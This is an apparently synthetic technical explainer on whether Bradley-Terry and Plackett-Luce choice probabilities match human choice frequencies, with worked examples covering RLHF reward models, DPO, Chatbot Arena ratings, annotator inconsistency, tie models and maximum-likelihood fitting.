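# Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce preference models: do their choice probabilities match how often people choose?

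## How scores become choice probabilities

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each item a single number, its score, and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one item to the other. The Plackett-Luce model extends this to choices among several items and to complete rankings. Both grew out of the study of tournaments, tastes and consumer choice. AI developers now use them to train chatbots on human judgements of which answer is better, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots.

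A choice probability predicts how often people will choose an answer, so anyone with enough votes can check it. If the scores give answer A a 70% chance against answer B, people should choose A in about 70% of real comparisons between the two. A model can pick the favourite correctly in every pair and still give probabilities far from the rates at which people choose.

Ernst Zermelo published the rule in 1929 as a way to rate tournament players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the version for several options from an axiom about choice, and Robin Plackett applied it to rankings in 1975.

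### The two formulas

Write s(A) for the score of item A and exp for the exponential function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the score difference, which papers usually write as σ. The score difference is therefore the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Suppose three answers to one prompt have scores A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. A leads B by one point, so its odds of winning are exp(1), about 2.72 to 1, and it wins 73.1% of the time. B also leads C by one point, so it beats C equally often. A leads C by two points, so its odds are exp(2), about 7.39 to 1, and it wins 88.1% of the time.

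Since 7.39 is 2.72 times 2.72, the frequencies for A against B and B against C determine the frequency for A against C in the model. If people chose A over C 80% of the time, no three scores could reproduce all three frequencies. Statisticians call this misspecification.

The Plackett-Luce model gives each item on offer a chance in proportion to the exponential of its score:

P(A first) = exp(s(A)) / (sum of exp(s) over all items on offer)

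In the example, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first choice is therefore A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%. A ranking is produced by removing the winner and choosing again from what remains. The ranking A, B, C has probability 66.5% times 73.1% (the probability of choosing B over C), or 48.6%, while the reverse order has probability 2.4%. With two items, the formula is the same as Bradley-Terry. The ranking probabilities also agree with Bradley-Terry. The three rankings that place A above B have probabilities of 48.6%, 17.9% and 6.6%, which sum to 73.1%, the Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A over B.

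### Where the formulas come from

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, and different people give different answers. Random utility models represent this variation by adding random noise to each item's score every time someone chooses. The person picks the item with the highest total. The distribution of the noise determines the formula for the choice probabilities.

Luce's formula follows from adding independent Gumbel noise to each item's score. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that statisticians also use to model the largest of many random draws. Yellott (1977) gives a short proof in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* and credits the result to Holman and Marley. A Gumbel draw is −log Y, where Y is a random waiting time with an average of 1 (an exponential variable). An item with score s therefore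 has a total of s − log Y, or −log(Y / exp(s)). The item with the highest total is the one with the smallest Y / exp(s), which is itself a waiting time for an event that happens at rate exp(s).

The choice is now equivalent to a race between alarm clocks that ring at random, with rates 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The chance that a given clock rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the Plackett-Luce formula. The time already elapsed doesn't affect when the remaining clocks ring, so the same formula applies to them for second place, and repeating this for each place gives the probability of a full ranking. For two items, the difference between two independent Gumbel draws has a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

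Louis Thurstone had proposed the same scheme in 1927 with normal noise. In the simplest version of his model, the noise has equal variance for every item, and the win probability follows a normal curve of the score difference instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. Yellott recounts that Thurstone regarded the normal curve as provisional and suggested trying others. The curve that turns a score difference into a probability is called the link function. The table compares three link functions, each scaled so that a one-point gap gives a win probability of 73.1%. Yellott works through a further case, exponential noise.

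| Noise on each score | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gumbel (Bradley-Terry) | 73.1% | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| Normal (Thurstone) | 73.1% | 89.1% | 99.3% |
| Exponential | 73.1% | 85.5% | 95.8% |

Luce noticed in 1959 that his predictions for pairs were almost the same as Thurstone's. At a score gap of 2, the two predictions differ by one percentage point, and it would take about 4,000 votes on that pair to separate them by two standard errors. At a gap of 4, about 600 votes would be enough, because the lower-scored option is more than twice as likely to be chosen under Luce's logistic curve as under Thurstone's model.

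Yellott's thought experiment gives a reason to prefer Gumbel noise beyond its tidy formula. Suppose someone chooses among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then among k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the total chance of picking coffee should stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the Gumbel version guarantees this.

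Yellott also proved that pair comparisons cannot identify Gumbel noise, because other distributions produce exactly the same pair probabilities. Choices among three items can distinguish Gumbel noise from those distributions. Bradley-Terry may therefore fit a dataset of pairwise votes perfectly, and we would still not know whether Plackett-Luce predicts choices among three items.

### Reward models, DPO and leaderboards

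Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the formula to turn comparisons into a training signal. An early example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), had people compare short segments of an agent's behaviour. For chatbots, labelers compare answers to the same prompt. A separate network, the reward model, learns to output a score for any prompt and answer, and the chatbot then trains to produce answers that score highly. The loss on one comparison is

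loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where r is the reward model's score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. A comparison costs 0.31 if the reward model already has the preferred answer one point ahead and 1.31 if it has it one point behind. For a single pair with many votes, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of votes, so the training pulls towards human frequencies. When no set of scores can match every pair, it settles on a compromise that depends on which pairs the data contain.

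For the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine answers per prompt. It then split each ranking into all its pairs, up to 36, and applied the loss above to each pair. This differs slightly from Plackett-Luce. For the ranking A, B, C, multiplying the three pair probabilities gives 47.1%, while the Plackett-Luce formula gives 48.6%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people pick the best of four texts and used the Plackett-Luce first-choice probability directly. Their paper prints the loss without its minus sign. Such judgements are noisy. On four-way choices for two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

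Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual RLHF goal, which is to maximise reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from a reference model. The best possible policy for that goal has a known form: the probability of each answer is its probability under the reference model, times exp(r/β), divided by a constant for the prompt. Solving for r gives

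r(answer) = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π is the model in training and π_ref the reference. In the difference between two rewards the prompt term cancels. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression that contains only the probabilities of the two answers under the two language models, and DPO trains on that. So a DPO-trained model also implies a choice probability for any two answers. With β at 0.1, say, suppose training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The implied preference for the first is only 53.5%. To imply 73.1%, its probability would have to rise relative to the other's by a factor of exp(10), about 22,000. For long texts, whose probabilities are products over many words, such factors are less outlandish than they sound.

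Leaderboards fit one score per chatbot instead of one per answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes. The site had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. The fit minimises the same logistic loss over those votes. Chiang and colleagues replaced the site's earlier Elo ratings with Bradley-Terry coefficients, which they judged better for statistical estimation.

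The site, now called Arena, still works this way, but its formula now has extra terms. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from battles inside ordinary chats. Voters in these battles favoured the model on the left, and also models from the same organisation as the one that had written the earlier turns, so their choices depended on something besides the two models' scores. Arena added a term to the fit for each bias.

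### Shifting and stretching the scores

Adding 10 to every score in the example, so that A = 12, B = 11 and C = 10, multiplies each exponential by exp(10). This factor cancels from the top and bottom of both formulas, so the probabilities don't change. The zero point is therefore a convention. Chiang and colleagues fix one chatbot's coefficient at 0, and the InstructGPT team shifted its rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

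Reward models leave more freedom in the scores, because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues note that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the rewards changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy. So if an answer to one prompt has a reward of 3 and an answer to another has a reward of 2, the rewards don't show which answer people like better.

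Multiplying is another matter. Double the scores to 4, 2 and 0, and A beats B 88.1% of the time instead of 73.1%, and C 98.2% instead of 88.1%. Halve them, and the figures fall to 62.2% and 73.1%. The order never changes. (A probability of exactly 50% is the one exception, because a zero gap stays zero.)

The size of a score gap measures preference relative to noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit with a version of Bradley-Terry in which each prompt has its own noise level and the choice probability is σ(reward gap / noise level). Doubling both the reward gap and the noise level leaves every choice probability unchanged, so binary choices can reveal only their ratio. A small score gap may mean that people care little about the difference, or that they judge it erratically.

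Some published scores were also rescaled after fitting. Ziegler and colleagues normalise their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1, so a difference of 1 no longer means a 73.1% chance of being chosen unless the variance was already 1. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe multiplying Arena's coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000 so that they resemble chess ratings. They call this change cosmetic, which is true if the reader reverses it correctly. The chess formula uses powers of ten, so a 200-point lead means about 76%, as in a worked example from the University at Buffalo. If someone multiplied natural-log scores by 400, the same lead would mean 62%.

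Leaderboard gaps can translate into modest win rates. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, shows a sample top ten in which first and tenth place are 63 points apart. Under the chess formula, the first-place model would beat the tenth-place model 59% of the time.

### What the probabilities assume

Five assumptions stand behind the numbers, and votes can contradict each of them.

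- Each item has one score, which settles all its comparisons. People cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a majority.
- The link is logistic. A one-point gap means 73.1% between two excellent answers and between two terrible ones, and large gaps approach 100% at the logistic curve's pace.
- Judgements are independent once the scores are fixed. The InstructGPT team had trouble here: the pairs from one ranking were so correlated that shuffling them into a single dataset made the reward model overfit in one pass.
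- Other options have no effect. The odds of A over B are 2.72 to 1 whether or not C is on offer, a condition that economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and that near-duplicate options tend to break.
- A population behaves like one chooser. The scores describe everybody's preferences, and disagreement counts as noise.

The derivation assumes a single chooser, which is easy to overlook. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes a standard pipeline that gives each annotator separate utilities plus Gumbel noise, then fits a single reward function to everyone's pooled choices. Bradley-Terry can hold exactly for each annotator but fail for the pool. If half the annotators value A three points above B and the other half value it one point below, the two halves choose A 95.3% and 26.9% of the time, an average of 61.1%. The average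 gap is one point in A's favor, for which the formula gives 73.1%.

Nagpal (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, which shows that Plackett-Luce has the same mathematical form as the Cox model, a standard tool for survival times. Both formulas suit cases where one item's whole distribution of utilities lies above the other's. This pattern doesn't hold when some people love one answer and others detest it, while everybody finds the other answer passable. Nagpal expects Plackett-Luce to misestimate preferences on polarising subjects.

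*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar list, says that practice often violates it, and includes Plackett-Luce among the extensions motivated by these violations. Plackett-Luce solves only part of the problem. It can treat a ranking as a single judgement, which deals with the correlation between the ranking's pairs, but for any two items it is the same as Bradley-Terry, with one score per item and a logistic link.

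### Calibration

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) intuitively describes training as adjusting a reward model's win probabilities until they align with the human win rates in the data. This agreement is called calibration. If a model is calibrated, people choose the favourite in 70% of the pairs where the model gives the favourite a 70% probability, and the same holds for every other probability.

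Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which people choose the option the model scores higher, doesn't measure whether the model's probabilities match how often people choose each option. If scores of 2, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C match people's choices exactly, a model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 has the same accuracy because it ranks the options in the same order. But it predicts that people will choose A over B 88.1% of the time, when they actually do so 73.1% of the time.

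A model can also be calibrated without predicting the right probability for each pair. Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, which is too few to measure how often people choose each option, so a calibration check has to group pairs with similar predictions. If the predictions in a group are all about 70%, the model passes when the higher-scored options are chosen 70% of the time overall, even if the true probability is 90% for half the pairs and 50% for the other half.

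## Deciding which human frequency to match, and collecting it

If a model gives answer A a 70% chance of being chosen over answer B, that figure could be compared with three human frequencies: how often one person chooses A when asked repeatedly, the share of people in a population who choose A, or the share of labels in a dataset that favour A. The last depends on how the dataset's organisers picked annotators, removed careless ones and handled ties.

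The right frequency to match depends on the use. An assistant that adapts to one user needs that user's own frequency, and a public leaderboard needs a population's. Training fits the labels, whichever frequency the developer wants. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the usual convention that the probability describes the whole population and each label is the vote of one random member.

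With one vote per pair, nobody can tell which kind of variation produced the labels. Take three imaginary groups of annotators:

| Group | One vote favours A | The same person votes the same way twice | Two different people agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone wavers and chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | 100% | 58% |
| 75% prefer A, 25% prefer B, and everyone clicks at random a fifth of the time | 70% | 82% | 58% |

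Votes from new people don't help tell the three groups apart, because two strangers agree equally often in all of them. Asking the same person again does help, but the 82% in the last row could also come from attentive people who waver a little.

### How often people repeat their own choices

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, gave 80 students ten choices between lotteries. They repeated each question several times, far apart, without warning the students. When asked the same questions three times, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one. Later, the students answered seven of the questions three times in a row, knowing that they were repeats, and 71% still changed at least one answer.

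Nearly all the switching happened on the four questions without an obvious winner. In the spaced version, between 39% and 51% of students switched on each of those four, compared with at most 6% on each of the other six. Closeness in value doesn't explain the pattern. One of the six offered a choice between a certain 17 tokens and an even chance of 17 or 18. The average payoffs differed by half a token, and 6% of students switched. On one of the four, the average payoffs differed by 7.25 tokens, and 39% switched. If the scores were average payoffs, Bradley-Terry would predict more switching on the first of these questions than on the second. The prediction still failed after adjusting for each student's attitude to risk.

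*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews three common explanations for such switching: preferences change from moment to moment, people make mistakes, or people randomise on purpose. All three probably happen. In the 2015 experiment, 29% of the students paid for a coin flip at least once, and most of those who switched on consecutive repeats said they had meant to. Someone who is hedging may answer A, then B, then A because of the earlier answers, so three votes in a row aren't three independent draws, and it is safer to space repeats out and leave them unannounced.

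*WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), which presents a benchmark for systems that generate video, has data more relevant to AI output than choices between lotteries are. Seven annotators compared clips from six systems on 50 prompts, for a total of 750 pairs. One annotator, a co-author, judged all 750 pairs twice under separate accounts and made the same choice on 673 (89.7%). Different annotators agreed 66.9% of the time on average.

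An agreement rate has to be converted into a preference frequency. If a person picks their favourite with frequency q on each occasion, independently, two passes agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement of 89.7% means q = 94.6%. For two people from the pool, the same calculation converts 66.9% agreement into a 79.1% majority. The log-odds of these frequencies are 2.85 and 1.33, so a Bradley-Terry model that matched this one annotator would need score gaps about twice as wide as one that matched the pool, for the same videos. The calculation treats all pairs as equally hard; if they vary, both average frequencies are lower. One insider's consistency is also weak evidence about annotators in general.

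People may also recognise a repeated pair and simply give their old answer again. In *FiRE* (2026), a project on grading machine translation, researchers tested language models on reversed pairs but decided against testing people this way for that reason. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how alike two chatbot responses were, and repeated pairs after a substantial delay with the order reversed. The delay reduces recall, but the reversal is a problem if the aim is to measure wavering, because any habit of favouring the left-hand response then counts as inconsistency.

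Few datasets of preferences between chatbot responses include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person, so test-retest figures are scarce. One comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants saw two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%).

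With 75 comparisons, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 57% to 79%, and it should be wider because only ten people made the comparisons. Participants could also switch to "about the same", which counted as a failure to repeat, so 50% isn't the chance level. People who had first called an answer "much better" repeated their choice 73.9% of the time, against 58.6% for "slightly better". It is plausible that people repeat stronger preferences more often, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points.

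Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether such frequencies are always worth matching. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same routine reply to "Hello". Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one option in 75% of contexts can express a weak but real preference. They see no preference at all in the "Hello" case, and they put 25 of the 44 cases in that class. These cases show that a person's choices can have a measurable frequency even when they reflect little or no preference. They are weak evidence of how often people would reverse a comparison,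 because a 100-point scale leaves more room for drift than a choice between two answers.

### How many votes a frequency takes

If votes are independent, a frequency p measured from n votes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true frequency of 70%, four votes give a standard error of 23 percentage points. The measured share can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and in 35% of such pairs the option people choose 70% of the time would get two votes or fewer. At the same true frequency, a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points requires 81 votes, and plus or minus 5 points requires about 323.

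Getting 323 votes on each of the 750 video pairs would take about 242,000 votes, roughly as many as Chatbot Arena had collected in total by January 2024. Inbasekar and colleagues had 2,696 votes, an average of 3.6 per pair.

Most projects instead pool votes from different comparisons. The 2,696 votes cover 15 pairings of video systems, or about 180 votes per pairing. If the votes are independent, that gives a standard error of 3.4 percentage points at a 70% preference rate. The pooled figure measures how often people prefer one system's clips to another's over these 50 prompts, which may be the right frequency for a leaderboard. But a reward model has to predict how often people prefer one particular answer to another, and pooling by system doesn't measure that. Calibration checks pool votes by predicted probability instead.

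Independence also fails when a few people cast many votes. Suppose the target is a population's share, and 32 people who never change their minds each judge one pair ten times. Treating the 320 votes as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points, but the correct figure is 8.1 points because each person's repeat votes add no information. Repeat votes are needed to measure how often a person's choice varies, but they waste money when the goal is to measure a population.

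Average preferences can be stable even when individual votes are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on where people prefer advertisements in chatbot responses, repeatedly split the judgements into random halves, compared the placement preferences in each half, and found a reliability of about 0.97. However, a bias shared by all the annotators would appear in both halves, so it would not lower this figure.

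### Who votes and how they answer

A population share describes only the people who voted. In the video study, four of the seven annotators were experts, but the other three cast 61% of the votes. In the ChatGPT study, each participant judged answers based on their own life, so nobody else could cast a comparable vote, and a population share for a single pair hardly makes sense.

Screening out inconsistent annotators also changes which people the frequencies describe. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. The more consistent half of annotators gave ratings 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more permissive. Part of this link could be an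 artefact of how consistency is measured, since someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent.

*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how robots should act around people, uses a milder version. Every participant answers the same 20 scenarios again, and those whose answers change less get more weight. This too moves the result away from counting everyone equally. Datasets with several annotators per pair are needed to tell whether the remaining differences between people are real disagreement.

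Presentation order is easier to deal with. Suppose people would choose A over B 70% of the time with no position effect, and appearing on the left adds 0.3 to an answer's log-odds. Then A wins 76% of the time on the left and 63% on the right. Random placement, which both *WORLDJEN* and *LLMAdBench* used, gives 69.6%. If A always appeared on the left, its win rate would converge on 76%, and collecting more votes would not correct it. An organiser can measure the effect without asking anyone twice by showing the two orders to different random groups.

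Many interfaces also ask how strong a preference is, and people use the strength labels very differently. Among the seven video annotators, the share of votes marked "much better" ranged from 5.2% to 62.6%. Inbasekar and colleagues used only who won in their Bradley-Terry fit. In a separate fit, they weighted the three labels 3, 2 and 1. With those weights, the most emphatic annotator's average vote counts 1.4 times as much as the most restrained annotator's, and the weighted share of votes no longer estimates how often people choose A.

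Discarding weak preferences has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested on only the 291 pairs with "much better" judgements, because the "slightly better" ones had proved unstable. This is a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but if A's supporters feel strongly and B's only mildly, the filter removes mostly votes for B. A's measured frequency then rises even though no one's preference has changed.

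### Inattentive annotators

Liu and colleagues model carelessness with one number, η, the share of labels an annotator gives with full attention. The rest are coin flips. If p is the frequency among attentive judgements, the labels favour A with frequency

ηp + (1 − η)/2

With η at 80%, true frequencies of 70%, 90% and 99% become 66%, 82% and 89.2%. The corresponding log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.66, from 2.20 to 1.52 and from 4.60 to 2.11. Carelessness therefore shrinks large gaps by a greater factor than small ones, and no measured frequency can exceed 90%. Bradley-Terry probabilities can approach 100%, so the model would not fit these labels exactly even if it described attentive people perfectly. Anyone who knows η can recover the true frequency by subtracting (1 − η)/2 from the measured frequency and dividing by η.

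Finding η is the hard part. A company can have an expert check a sample of labels, but on preferences an honest annotator may just disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four datasets a reliable check would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator, because so many pairs are close calls. They propose slipping in duplicates instead. If an attentive annotator re-decides by coin flip on a share δ of pairs, the two labels agree with probability

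1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

The 89.7% agreement in the video study gives η(1 − δ) = 0.794. The annotator may have paid attention to 79% of the pairs and never wavered, or paid attention to all of them and wavered on 21%. Duplicates alone can't show which. Liu and colleagues expect δ to be small for a committed annotator, but the lottery experiment and the three-day retest both suggest that it isn't small on close pairs. If so, a bonus for consistency would reward people for remembering their answers or for following a simple rule, such as picking the longer option.

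Checks that have a right answer avoid this. *LLMAdBench* used a question with a verifiable answer, and the ChatGPT study dropped 151 of 972 judgements for failed checks, incomplete pairs or other abnormal behaviour. The video interface locked the voting buttons until both clips had played for ten seconds. Such measures catch inattentive people, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators who pass attention checks still give contradictory ratings.

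### Ties

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that draws make up roughly 30–40% of votes in three datasets from Chatbot Arena. The treatment of draws can change a frequency more than anything discussed above. Suppose 100 people compare A and B, and 42 choose A, 18 choose B and 40 call it a draw. If the analyst drops the draws, A's frequency is 70%. If each draw counts as half a win for both, it is 62%. If the interface had forced a choice, as the video study's did, A's frequency would depend on the 40 undecided people. It would be 62% if they split evenly and 70% if they split in the same proportion as the other 60.

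Both ways of handling ties are in use. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar responses before DPO. Chatbot Arena's online Bradley-Terry ratings treated a draw as a simultaneous win and loss. A model fitted one way and checked the other will look miscalibrated even if the fit is perfect. For example, a model fitted without ties might predict 70% where the votes with ties included come to 62%, which makes it look overconfident.

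Two older models give ties a probability of their own. Write a for exp(s(A)) and b for exp(s(B)). The Rao-Kupper model (1967) is

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / ((a + θb)(b + θa))

and the Davidson model (1970) is

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

P(tie) = 2ν√(ab) / (a + b + 2ν√(ab))

Some papers write ν where this version has 2ν. Setting θ to 1 in Rao and Kupper's model, or ν to 0 in Davidson's, removes ties and gives back Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper reasoned that judges can't perceive small differences, so a judge reports a tie whenever the noisy difference between the items is below a threshold, log θ. Davidson wanted to keep Luce's rule that the odds of A winning rather than B are a to b, and made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

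Chen and colleagues set θ = 3 and ν = 1, so that evenly matched items tie half the time. With those values and a score gap of 1, the models give:

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, ties as half-wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rao-Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 81.3% | 68.3% |
| Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 73.1% | 62.2% |

If Davidson's model is right, dropping ties leaves exactly the Bradley-Terry probability, which is 73.1% for a gap of 1. Counting ties as half-wins gives 62.2%, the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 0.5. With ν = 1, counting ties this way halves the gap at every size, so Bradley-Terry fits the data from both procedures perfectly, and a good fit can't show which procedure was right. This also helps explain a result in *Polyrating* (2024), which split tie probabilities half and half on Chatbot Arena data. Davidson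 and Bradley-Terry predicted held-out votes almost equally well, and Rao-Kupper did worst.

Both tie models make ties most likely between evenly matched items, but Tang and colleagues doubt that a tie means the items are evenly matched. In their data, the gap between two chatbots' ratings had almost no relation to how often they tied, except that the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps had 4 to 11% fewer ties. This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the chance of a tie also changes little over small gaps under Davidson's formula. With ν = 1, it falls from 50% at a gap of 0 to 47% at a gap of 1.

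The link between prompts and draws is harder to dismiss. In a sample of 3,000 battles that GPT-4.1 graded, draws were 37% more likely for the easiest questions and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. For example, two chatbots of very different strength can both correctly name the capital of France. A tie model with a single ν for all prompts will predict too few draws on such questions and too many on others. Tang and colleagues also found that skipping rating updates after draws improved predictions of later battles by about 1–3% in relative terms, even though those battles included draws.

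## Fitting the model and reading what it returns

Suppose 100 people compare A with B, another 100 compare B with C, and another 100 compare A with C, with no ties. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood means finding the scores that make those votes most probable.

With a single pair, the fitted probability equals the observed share of votes. If 70 of 100 voters choose A over B and the model gives A a probability of p, the votes have log-likelihood 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 70%. The fitted score gap between A and B is then log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A single gap can match any share strictly between 0 and 100%.

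Three items have three frequencies but only two independent gaps. Take the earlier case that no scores can reproduce: people choose A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C 73.1%, and A over C 80%. The fitting goes like this:

1. Set every score to 0, so the model predicts 50% for every pair.
2. For each item, compare its actual wins with the wins the model predicts. A won about 153 of its 200 comparisons, and the model predicts 100.
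3. Raise the scores of items that won more than predicted, lower the others, and repeat until the totals agree.

The fitted scores are 0.82, 0 and −0.82, which imply choice probabilities of 69.4%, 69.4% and 83.7% for the three pairs. All three probabilities are wrong, yet A's predicted total (69.4 plus 83.7) equals its actual total. Whatever people prefer, maximum likelihood matches each item's total wins and not the frequency in each pair, so comparing total wins doesn't test the model.

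*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) describes chess ratings as the same procedure carried out one game at a time. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser in proportion to how unlikely the win was. A win by a player with a 10% chance of winning moves the ratings nine times as far as a win by a player with a 90% chance.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers usually build a reward model by adding a small output layer to a language model so that it returns one number. They then train the network's weights on the same likelihood, rather than adjusting a separate score for each answer. Changing the weights to fix one answer's score changes the scores of many others. For this reason, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that classical Bradley-Terry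 theory doesn't carry over directly to reward models.

### When some set of scores fits every pair

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead of assuming that scores exist. For a given prompt, let P(A, B) be the share of records in which A won and B lost. Scores that match every compared pair exist exactly when each answer has a positive number h such that

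P(A, B) / P(B, A) = h(A) / h(B)

The score is then log h. Under the model, the odds around any loop of comparisons must multiply to 1. In the example above, the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are 2.72, 2.72 and 0.25. Their product is 1.85, so no set of scores can reproduce all three.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that data always satisfy the condition if the winner is drawn from one source and the loser is drawn independently from another. Say a good chatbot writes A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a poor one writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time, and the good chatbot's answer always counts as the winner. A beats B in 15% of records and loses to B in 6%, which gives odds of 2.5. The odds of B over C are also 2.5, and those of A over C are 25% to 4%, or 6.25, which is 2.5 squared. Each answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its share among winners to its share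 among losers. Bradley-Terry fits perfectly here although nobody expressed a preference, so a good fit to synthetic pairs of this kind is not evidence about people. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly finds that the distributions of chosen and rejected answers determine the reward DPO learns, whether or not Bradley-Terry holds.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest checking whether the winning and losing answers are independent. If someone produced each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, winners and losers are strongly dependent, and Bradley-Terry becomes suspect. Independence guarantees Bradley-Terry, but the collected data can follow Bradley-Terry without independence, so this test can raise false alarms. Suppose four answers have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, people compare all pairs equally often, and their choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. When the top answer wins, the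 third-best is the loser 0.92 times as often as the worst. When the second-best wins, the ratio is 0.83. If winners and losers were independent, the two ratios would be equal.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When no scores fit, maximum likelihood still returns some. Pukdee and colleagues show which ones, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a pair with true frequency p and predicted probability q, this is

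D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is the average extra loss per vote from predicting q when the truth is p, and it is zero only if the two are equal. If people choose A 70% of the time, predicting 70% gives an average loss of 0.611 and predicting 50% gives 0.693, so the divergence of the 50% prediction is 0.082. A prediction of 90% is also 20 points off, but errors towards certainty add more loss, and its divergence is 0.154. The divergence rises to 0.778 for a prediction of 99% and is infinite for 100%.

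The Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average of these divergences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. With ample data, the fit is therefore the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true frequencies, as measured by this weighted average. If some set of scores matches the true frequencies for every pair, the fit recovers them whatever the weights. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong.

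Suppose, for example, that people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. The odds of these three choices multiply to 12.7. The table gives the fitted probabilities for four ways of dividing the comparisons among the three pairs.

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | A over B (true 70%) | B over C (true 70%) | A over C (true 30%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 100, 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
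| 100, 100, 10 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 77.9% |
| 100, 100, 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| 10, 100, 100 | 22.1% | 65.2% | 34.8% |

With equal numbers, every item wins as often as it loses, so the model gives all items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Those predictions are useless for any single pair, but they don't produce a false ranking.

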